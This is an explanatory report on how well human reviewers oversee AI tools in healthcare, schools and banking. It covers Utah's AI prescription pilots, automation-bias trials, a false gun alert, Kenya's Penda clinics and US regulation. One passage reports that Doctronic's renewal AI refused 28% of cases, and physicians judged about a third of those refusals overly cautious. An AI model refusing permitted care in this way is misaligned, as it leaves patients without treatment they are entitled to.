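Utah is testing a staged schedule on real patients. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. The AI uses face scans and a questionnaire, and it can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin. It does not cover severe acne. These limits reduce the need for review because they prevent the most dangerous prescriptions.

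Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample. Published accounts differ on the details:

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | ABC News, citing the company |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | One physician approves each prescription | Two physicians independently approve each prescription |
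| Up to 500 patients | Physician reviews cases daily | Physician reviews every case at least weekly |
| Afterwards | Weekly review of a sample | Monthly review of a 10% sample, plus every escalation or side effect |

*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) and *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (ABC News, 2026) describe a Utah pilot of AI-issued prescriptions. According to the company's post quoted by ABC News, the first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the AI must reach 95% agreement with physicians and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

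The rule of three estimates how high the true error rate could still be after a stage with no errors. After 100 patients, it could be as high as about 3%. After 500, it could be about 0.6%, or 60 errors among 10,000 patients. That is probably an acceptable basis for loosening review of a mild skin cream, but a poor one for a drug that could kill someone. These limits also assume that physicians spot every error, but a reaction that appears two months later won't be in the first month's count.

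The agreement target allows five disagreements in 100 cases. With five, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 11%. If the state applied READY's standard and required the lower confidence bound to reach 95%, the AI could have at most one disagreement in its first 100 cases. The company says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations before the pilot, so it set a target slightly below the agreement rate it already claimed.

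Results from an earlier Utah pilot show why "agreement" needs a definition. An AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Physicians reviewing its first five months agreed with 91% of its decisions to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case, and at least one of the two supported the renewal 97% of the time. Doctronic's AI would meet Nolla's 95% target by the second figure but not the first.

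The 91% agreement rate from the first review is the better measure, because seeking second opinions only on disputed cases can raise the rate but never lower it. A fairer method would also send a second physician some of the renewals that the first had accepted. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since started an independent review. Similarly, Nolla's chief medical adviser is one of the physicians overseeing its pilot.

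The AI declined to renew in 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those refusals overly cautious. Doctronic's co-chief executive said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well help patients, but the physicians would not have reviewed the tuned system. READY calls for a new test after a material change to the agent. The equivalent in a staged pilot would be a temporary return to full review.

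Doctronic's review schedule is longer than Nolla's, as it should be for drugs that treat conditions such as diabetes and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review of the first 250 patients and later review of the next 1,000. Fierce Healthcare instead reports that a 10% sample follows the first 250. If reviewers found no errors, checking all 1,000 patients would lower the upper limit on the error rate to 0.3%, while checking 10% of them would lower it only to 3%.

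A percentage is a poor way to set sample size because it can leave a small programme with too few cases to detect errors. If Nolla's AI wrote 300 prescriptions in a month, a 10% sample would contain 30, and finding no errors in them would still be consistent with an error rate of about 10%. If 10 of the 300 were wrong, the sample would have roughly a one-in-three chance of containing none of them. A small programme should review a fixed number of cases large enough to detect the error rate of concern, even if that means reviewing nearly all of them.

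The pilots have also raised the question of who should approve each step. In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for Doctronic's pilot to stop, saying it had learned of the arrangement only after the system was live. The state defended its vetting and set up a joint working group with the board. Nolla consulted the medical board before launching. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), binds the company to the safety protocol it proposed and prevents it from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm. Every party must sign any amendment to the protocol, so the state can't use the amendment clause to impose closer review on its own if later samples reveal problems.

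## Whether human reviewers catch the tool's errors

Reviewers often miss a tool's errors, but the staged schedules in Utah, like most demands for human oversight, rely on reviewers to catch them. Reviewers accept wrong outputs from a tool that is usually right, and they ignore correct ones from a tool that raises too many false alarms. Their working conditions affect how often they do either.

### What a reviewer needs

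A reviewer needs enough time to look at each case. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had signed off on more than 300,000 denied claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna covered for that diagnosis, and the doctors approved the resulting denials in batches.

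Cigna replied that these reviews take place after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. That timing limits the harm, although a patient may still receive a bill. It does not show that a doctor considered each claim. Patients sued in federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025 a judge dismissed some of their legal claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether the doctors' review was adequate.

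A reviewer also needs information that does not come from the tool. A nurse who receives a sepsis alert can examine the patient, but a compliance officer who sees only an AI's summary of a file can check little beyond whether the summary makes sense. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes an extreme case, in which a hospital buys a tool because it detects patterns in scans that people cannot see. A doctor cannot verify that tool's output by looking at the same scan, and would need something else, such as a biopsy.

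Reviewers' skill and their authority to reject the tool's output also matter. Htin notes that social workers take the blame for overriding a risk score if a tragedy follows, and for accepting it if the score was biased. He calls such a person a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs responsibility for a system they cannot really control.

Finally, reviewers need to see errors often enough to stay alert, which is harder when the tool makes few. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or about one in 44. If a tool were wrong once in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who checked 50 cases a day would see about one error a month.

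People sometimes trust a machine even after seeing it fail. Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. Although they had already seen it malfunction, every participant followed it towards a blocked exit instead of using a clearly marked safe one.

### Alerts to emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen

In Copenhagen, nurses and paramedics answer medical emergency calls. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested whether alerts from a machine learning model helped them recognise cardiac arrests in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021). From September 2018 to December 2019, the model analysed live calls and updated its estimate of the probability of cardiac arrest every second.

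When the probability passed a threshold, the system randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. It showed a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen in one group and recorded the alert without showing it in the other. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

The main comparison covered 654 calls about cardiac arrests confirmed in Denmark's cardiac arrest registry. It excluded some calls, including those where someone had started CPR before phoning.

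| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher gave CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

The difference in recognition was not statistically significant (P = 0.15), and the alerts did not make dispatchers faster. On average, the model raised its alert about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest. In 22 calls, the dispatcher did not recognise the arrest despite a correct alert on the screen.

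The trial had little chance of showing a large benefit. Blomberg and colleagues had planned it around a difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 points. The results are consistent with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7, so a modest benefit is still possible.

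False alarms probably explain some of the dispatchers' reluctance. About 82% of the alerts in the group that saw them were false. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the alerts also came without any explanation. Because of server problems, the model processed only three-quarters of all calls. Dispatchers could not tell whether it was running, so they could not treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, which may have been a good thing.

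Dispatchers may have been wrong to ignore the alerts, though. If they had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests. They would also have sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. That would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by only 2.7%, partly because dispatchers had already sent a full response to the other 2,764 calls that the model wrongly flagged. A service with spare ambulances might reasonably accept the extra responses in order to recognise more arrests.

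The model performed about as well on live calls as on past ones, with sensitivities of 85.0% and 84.1%. Local validation had therefore measured the model's performance accurately, but it could not predict how dispatchers would use it. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have given dispatchers more training and that the model needed to produce fewer false alarms.

### Physicians who receive wrong advice

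The dispatchers underused a tool that often detected cardiac arrests they had missed. Trials with physicians have found the opposite problem, automation bias, in which people accept advice they should reject.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Reviewers scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in.

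Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8 to 20). Because only half of the recommendations in the flawed-advice group contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points. The advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted it.

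The trial does not separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. The comparison group received correct recommendations on all six cases, which probably raised its scores. A third group with no AI would have shown how much of the difference came from physicians being misled. A tool that is wrong half the time is also unusually bad, but reviewers should find it easier to stay suspicious of it than of one that is wrong once in 50 cases.

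*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that an AI made by itself. The 46 participants, all working in dermatology, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they then saw the answer and cited sources from a system called CORA, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

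What they did when CORA disagreed with them depended heavily on the citations:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The citations may not have caused all of this difference, because a physician whom CORA had already persuaded may have been more inclined to judge that its sources supported its answer. But the pattern is a concern for any law firm or hospital that treats citations as a safeguard, because reviewers are least likely to reject a wrong answer when it has a plausible source.

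In the published counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physician had started with the right answer in 48 of these and kept it in 31. In the other 44, the physician had also started with a wrong answer and never switched to the right one. Physicians therefore ended up with the right answer in only about a third of the cases where CORA was wrong.

CORA alone would have been right in 87.5% of decisions, compared with 82.6% for the physicians using it. In 61 cases, the physicians started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's right one. Physician review therefore lowered accuracy on these questions, much as the earlier arithmetic on reviewer quality predicts. Exam questions probably favour the AI because they contain all the relevant information in writing, whereas a dermatologist seeing a patient in person can look more closely at the rash.

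Other trials have found that adding a physician does not reliably improve on the AI alone. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion. But the physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

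Reviewers can also catch an error without preventing the harm. On October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. An AI system called Omnilert, which searches school camera footage for guns, raised an alert about him. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

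| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a safety facilitator with the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

The reviewers made the right decision within about two minutes, but police still came 17 minutes later. Allen said officers pointed guns at him, ordered him to his knees and handcuffed him, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

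Under the district's rules, only its central safety office could validate an alert and notify the police. But the system also sent alerts to principals and other staff "for awareness purposes". The principal received this alert as a text message, opened the video and enlarged the image. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that someone viewing the image this way on a phone could miss the cancellation message, The Baltimore Banner reported. The principal noticed the cancellation only after trying to reach safety staff and speaking to the police.

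The principal in effect reviewed the same picture a second time, without knowing the first reviewers' conclusion. Calling the police was an understandable response to what looked like a student with a gun. Fifteen people received the notification, ten of them in the police department, and each additional recipient made it more likely that someone would act on an alert the safety office had already cancelled.

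Omnilert's staff may also have reviewed the image. Matthews (2026) says in *What is Omnilalert?* that company staff review alerts above a set threshold before schools receive them. If they reviewed this one, they let through an error that school officials later caught.

A company spokesperson said lighting and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun, but the inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand. The inspector general also found no sign of racial bias, on the grounds that the software does not consider race. That reasoning is weak, since software can make more errors for one group without using race as an input. Testing for bias would require comparing false alarm rates between groups. Allen's grandfather still believes race played a part.

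The district sent staff thousands of alerts over roughly two years, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Reviewers who cancel almost every alert may eventually cancel one about a real gun, but without them, police might come to a school every week.

The inspector general could not confirm that principals had received the in-person training the district described, because there were no attendance logs. The report recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training staff twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained administrators and police. In November 2026, Allen and three other students sued the company, the county, school officials and police officers. The students allege in their complaint that school officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", according to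 Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools*.

More training might help, but a simpler remedy would be to send principals an alert only after the safety office has validated it. They would then not have to notice a cancellation.

### Penda Health's clinics in Kenya

The best evidence that people can work well with a monitoring tool comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during the visit. It shows a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell for moderate ones and a red pop-up for serious ones. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they don't have to change their plan.

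Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits the tool, AI Consult, with prompting her to refer the child to a specialist, who diagnosed a heart defect. She said the child would otherwise have gone home.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits from January to April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had it then looked for errors in a sample of 5,666 visits. The clinicians with the tool made fewer errors, mostly after the first month:

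| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction in main period |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (could be chance) | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% (could be chance) | 12.7% |

In the first month, Penda trained clinicians and then mostly left them to use the tool. It later appointed colleagues to coach them and told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed at about 40% among clinicians without access to the tool, for whom the software logged alerts but did not show them.

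Changes to the tool probably contributed, along with coaching. During the first month, Penda reduced the average response time to under three seconds and stopped the tool from asking for tests that its clinics did not offer. Before the study, it had also changed when the tool checked the notes. An early version checked them only when the patient was leaving for the laboratory or pharmacy, by which time clinicians had often explained the plan and were uncomfortable changing it. The later version checked each part of the notes as soon as the clinician finished it.

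Ranking clinicians by their unresolved alerts risks rewarding them for agreeing with the tool even when it is wrong. Penda had reviewed its red alerts and found them generally good, so the risk there was probably small. At a hospital with a less accurate tool, the ranking could encourage automation bias. It would be better to review a sample of overrides and give clinicians credit for the justified ones.

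The tool's colours were informative, but a clinician who took a green tick to mean "correct" would often be mistaken. Physicians found treatment errors in 34% of the visits where the tool's final treatment rating was green and 68% of those where it was red. The physicians' own ratings were unreliable, with kappa values of only 0.22 to 0.29 between two physicians rating the same visit. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

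*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of whether the tool improved patients' health. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

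The trial therefore found no clear benefit to patients, though it could have missed a small one because treatment failed less often than the researchers had expected. But an expert panel found that clinicians with the tool recorded appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans more often. Better notes may not affect most patients within two weeks, since many people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway.

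The trial added no incentives for clinicians to use the advice. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 20% of cases, partly followed it in 57% and did not follow it in 23%. The panel considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 72% of cases. Even allowing for what they might know that is not in the record, clinicians seem to have left a lot of good advice unused, as the dispatchers did in Copenhagen.

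### Designs that help

Many recommend that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the tool's output. Htin gives the example of a judge who writes down reasons for a sentence before seeing a defendant's risk score, and then has to reconcile the two if they differ. This should make it harder for the score to influence the judge's first impression.

The evidence that recording a judgment before seeing the tool's answer reduces errors is weaker than the recommendation implies. Chanda and colleagues had every physician answer first, so their study cannot show whether this helped, and the physicians still gave up many right answers. In the 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who used the tool did better than those with conventional resources, whether they gave their own answer before or after seeing the tool's. Recording a judgment first does let the deployer count how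 often the tool corrects people and how often it misleads them. It also takes time, so it suits a loan decision or a cancer diagnosis better than an emergency call.

A warning about a specific output may work better than general training. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who also ran the Pakistan trial, tested such warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians wrong advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on three of six cases. They told half of the physicians how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and showed them a traffic light and an accuracy rating, produced by three other LLMs, for each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

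The result is promising, but the trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which one helped. The traffic light is also an output checker, so a deployer would need to validate it on local cases too.

Explanations have a poor record of helping reviewers catch AI errors. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. An explanation is useful if the reviewer can check it against something else. For example, a lawyer reviewing an answer has to open the cited case and read the relevant passage, not merely see that there is a citation.

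Another option is to hide the tool's least certain outputs so that they can't mislead reviewers. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this helped overall but led to more missed cases. In a cancer clinic, the overall benefit might not justify the additional missed cases.

Deployers can also measure what share of errors their reviewers catch. *VITAL* recommends assessing the risk of a use before counting any safeguard, including the reviewer, and then working out how much risk remains. Deployers need to know the share of errors caught to work out the remaining risk.

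Ordinary work may contain too few errors to measure how often reviewers catch them. A tool that is wrong in one output in 200 makes only about ten errors in 2,000 cases. A deployer could instead mix past cases with known errors into the normal queue, while making sure nobody acts on them. The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones, including fluent wrong answers with plausible citations, because otherwise reviewers who catch only obvious mistakes would score well. Planted errors also give reviewers practice at finding mistakes, which they rarely get with a very accurate tool.

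## Rules for hospitals and banks

US rules rarely require a hospital or bank to test a monitoring tool on its own cases, and the rules that do require it seldom carry a penalty. Five sets of rules and guidance cover most of these tools. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, has published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. A federal rule called HTI-1 makes developers of medical records software disclose facts about the predictive models they supply. Federal guidance called SR 26-2 applies to banks, and some financial firms in New York must also follow a binding regulation called Part 504.

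| | Who tests | On whose data | Before first use? | Who reviews the output | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Developer | Data the developer submits | Yes, before sale | Depends on the device's intended use | FDA action against the developer |
| Joint Commission and CHAI | Hospital, or a vendor for it | The hospital's | Yes, and afterwards | The hospital decides | Nothing |
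| HTI-1 | Nobody has to run a new test | Developer discloses existing results | Not applicable | Not covered | Developer may lose certification |
| SR 26-2 | Bank staff or outside experts | Results from the bank's own use, among others | Generally | Not specified for individual flags | Nothing, unless the bank also breaks a law or acts unsafely |
| Part 504 | The firm | The firm's | Yes, and afterwards | Investigators, under written procedures | State enforcement, including fines |

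### When software is exempt from device regulation

In 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision-support software from device regulation through the 21st Century Cures Act. The software has to meet four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them and includes an alarm for sepsis or stroke among its examples:

| To be exempt, software must | Sepsis alarm |
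|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from equipment that measures the body | Passes if it uses separate entries in the medical record |
| Display, analyse or print medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines | Passes |
| Support a health professional with recommendations, without directing the decision | Fails, because an alarm is a specific diagnostic output or directive |
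| Let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it | Fails, because the decision is urgent |

Software that fails any of the four criteria is a device, so the alarm is a device. The Epic Sepsis Model closely fits the description because it alerts clinicians to a condition that may be only hours away.

A sepsis tool could also count as a device because of the type of data it uses. The FDA treats a single blood pressure reading as medical information but a series of readings as a pattern. In one of its examples, software that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen measurements to spot a deteriorating patient is a device, partly because those measurements form a pattern. The agency acknowledges a continuum between medical information and a pattern, so a developer whose model takes in vital signs every few hours may not know which category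 its data fall into.

The exemption depends on human oversight. Congress saw less need for the FDA to check software when a clinician can check the reasons for its recommendations and decide independently. The FDA argues that this reasoning does not hold in an emergency, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review those reasons. It cites automation bias, which it says leads people to follow wrong advice and miss problems the software did not flag, especially under time pressure.

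For less urgent decisions, the FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians what the software is for, which data it needs, how they built and tested it, and whether any of a patient's data are missing. This information should let clinicians judge whether the patients in the development data resemble their own. In one example, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using a model trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The FDA still classes it as a device because the developer did not reveal enough about those cases or about the basis for each recommendation.

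This approach makes sense for emergencies, but elsewhere it assumes too much about clinicians' ability to catch errors. The FDA considers whether a clinician has the time and information to review a recommendation, but not whether clinicians catch the errors. The physicians in the Pakistan trial had time and training, yet flawed advice still lowered their scores. The FDA says developers may need to run usability tests in some cases. Tests that included wrong recommendations would provide much better evidence that clinicians can review the software's advice independently.

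The January 2026 guidance, which replaced a 2022 version, still treats software for urgent decisions as a device, but for a different reason. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA used to treat urgency as a reason why software was doing more than giving a recommendation. It now treats urgency as a reason why clinicians cannot review the basis for a recommendation. The law firm adds that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical".

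The FDA's examples help only when the prediction period is very short or long. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event can avoid device requirements, as can software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant. But the heart attack software becomes a device if it predicts an event within 24 hours. The FDA also considers software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure to be time-critical, but doesn't say how far ahead that software predicts. A developer whose tool predicts problems over the next two weeks would have to guess whether it counts as a device or ask the FDA.

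The FDA also no longer intends to enforce device requirements for software that gives one recommendation instead of a list, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion. A sepsis alarm still doesn't meet the criteria because of its urgency.

The guidance interprets a binding law but is not itself binding. A company that sells a device without the required clearance risks a warning letter, seizure of its product or a court order. These duties fall mainly on the developer, so a hospital that buys the software and never tests it has not broken the device rules.

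### Why clearance is not local validation

Most devices of moderate risk reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the developer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. On April 30, 2026, the FDA cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis flagging device this way. Company officials called it the first cleared AI device that detects sepsis before a clinician suspects it, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. If they are right, the Epic model had become standard equipment in hundreds of hospitals without such a clearance.

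Clearance gives a hospital some assurance that the FDA has examined the developer's evidence, and it covers a stated use. The FDA's *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026), for example, specifies that the device is not for monitoring how patients respond to sepsis treatment. But the FDA cannot know how quickly a particular hospital draws blood, how its nurses record oxygen or how many of its patients have cancer. A clearance would have applied equally to all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, although the share of correct alerts was twice as high at one as at another.

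Clearance also doesn't show that a device helps patients. In August 2026, Abulibdeh and colleagues published an analysis of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. *1,357 Devices Cleared, 3 Tested* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that they could link only 34 of the devices to prospective trials, and only three to research on deaths, illness or readmissions. The researchers searched a trial registry and a database of published papers, so they would have missed unpublished studies that companies sent to the FDA. But hospitals can't read those studies either, so they still have to find out for themselves what a device does for their patients.

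Medical device rules fit poorly when a hospital develops its own AI, as Duke did with Sepsis Watch. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create a separate framework for AI that academic medical centres build and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that these models should be regulated, but not under the same rules as commercial devices. A hospital that builds its own model can test it on its own patients' data, but the people who built the model may also be the people who judge it.

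### What the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend

On September 17, 2025, the Joint Commission and CHAI published *Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, which comes closer than the device rules to calling for local validation. Its seven parts cover governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, risk and bias, and training, according to Duane Morris' *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance on Provider Use* (2025).

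*New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), an opinion article in the medical journal JAMA, summarises advice to hospitals on risk and bias. Under this guidance, hospitals should look for risks and biases before and after deployment, ask vendors for information about bias, test on local data and run regular bias audits. They should also report AI safety events confidentially to independent organisations, which could help one hospital learn of a fault that another has already found.

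Hospitals should ask a vendor how it validated the tool and whether it can validate it locally, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*. They should also name the people responsible for monitoring the tool. They may build their own monitoring system or pay a company, such as their medical records software supplier, to provide monitoring.

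Letting the vendor run the test is practical for a small hospital that has no data scientists. But it also lets the vendor influence the definition of the condition, the choice of patients and the threshold, all of which changed the measured accuracy of the Epic model. A hospital that does this should at least make those choices itself and set the pass marks before the vendor sees any results.

CHAI's guidance sets no pass marks of its own. CHAI says hospitals may interpret "appropriate local validation" flexibly and fit it into their existing processes. This is reasonable because a 25-bed rural hospital cannot run the same test as Mass General Brigham. But a hospital could claim to have followed the guidance after testing a tool on 20 old cases, and a tool that caught all 20 might still miss up to about 14% of cases.

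The guidance is voluntary and non-binding, according to Yoo, Ratican and colleagues in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, so a hospital that ignores it faces no penalty from the Joint Commission. The two organisations plan to add detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification programme, according to 24x7's *Joint Commission, CHAI Release Initial Guidance*. The guidance could have more influence if the Joint Commission made local testing a condition of accreditation, which hospitals value because it helps them qualify for Medicare payments.

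### What developers must disclose about their models

A hospital can plan a better test if it knows how the developer built and tested the model. In January 2024, the federal office that certifies medical records software issued the HTI-1 rule, which requires developers to provide this information, often called a "model card", for predictive models they supply as part of certified software.

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of the information developers had to provide by the end of 2024, including the model's output, its intended use, out-of-scope uses, who funded it, and descriptions of the training and test data. Users must be able to access a plain-language version in the software.

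The full rule, from ONC (2024), also has fields for the model's performance on data from outside the developer's own sources and on local data. A developer may mark these as unavailable, so a model card can comply with the rule without containing evidence that the model works anywhere else. An empty field is still useful, because the hospital can infer that it may be the first to check. The rule does not cover a model that a hospital buys separately from a company with no certified records software.

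The same office has now proposed ending the model card requirements. It published the proposal, called HTI-5, on December 29, 2025, and took comments until February 27, 2026. HTI-5 would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven, and ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* states that one of the revisions would "fully remove" the model card requirements. The agency's website still presented HTI-5 as a proposal in August 2026. The duty to disclose remains in force until a final rule takes effect, and Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* advises developers not to remove their model cards before then.

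The agency says model cards have shown little clinical usefulness and that removing them fits the White House's policy of deregulation, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The people who choose a tool, set its threshold and design the local test most need a description of its training data, though model cards may be of little use at the bedside, where a nurse answering an alert is unlikely to open one. A team that doesn't know a model uses antibiotic orders as an input, for instance, may not think to test it on scores from before the doctor ordered any.

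Hospitals still need to test the tool themselves when the vendor discloses how it performs, because Michigan's results differed from Epic's information sheet. If the government drops the disclosure requirement, hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, although a large health system will find it easier than a small one to get it from Epic.

### SR 26-2 and how banks test models

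Banks have had federal guidance on testing models for longer than hospitals have. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The three agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on how the old principles applied to software used to detect money laundering, so SR 26-2 now covers those models too.

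The agencies start from an idea similar to local validation. They note that similar models at two banks may present different risks, and that a sound model can still do harm if a bank misuses it. If a regional bank bought a machine-learning model that scores customers' transactions for signs of money laundering, validating it under SR 26-2 would have three components.

The bank would assess the model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data suit the purpose. A model trained mostly on customers with regular monthly salaries might flag a farmer's large deposit after the harvest as suspicious. The bank could spot that risk before running any transactions through the model.

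Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened. The bank could run last year's transactions through the model and check whether it flagged the customers whom investigators had reported. But this would compare the model with the investigators' judgment, so if the model found a scheme they had missed, the flag would look like a false alarm. Having investigators review a sample of the new flags would partly solve this.

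Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. If the bank introduced instant payments, criminals could move money through several accounts within minutes, and a model that reviewed activity once a day might detect the transfers too late. The agencies let the bank decide how often to run these checks.

All of this work needs what the agencies call effective challenge, in which people with relevant expertise and enough independence to be objective examine the model critically and get problems fixed. They also need enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes, and this condition is the easiest to neglect. A junior analyst may correctly find that a model misses half of the suspicious transfers, but the finding is of little use if the head of the business line can ignore it.

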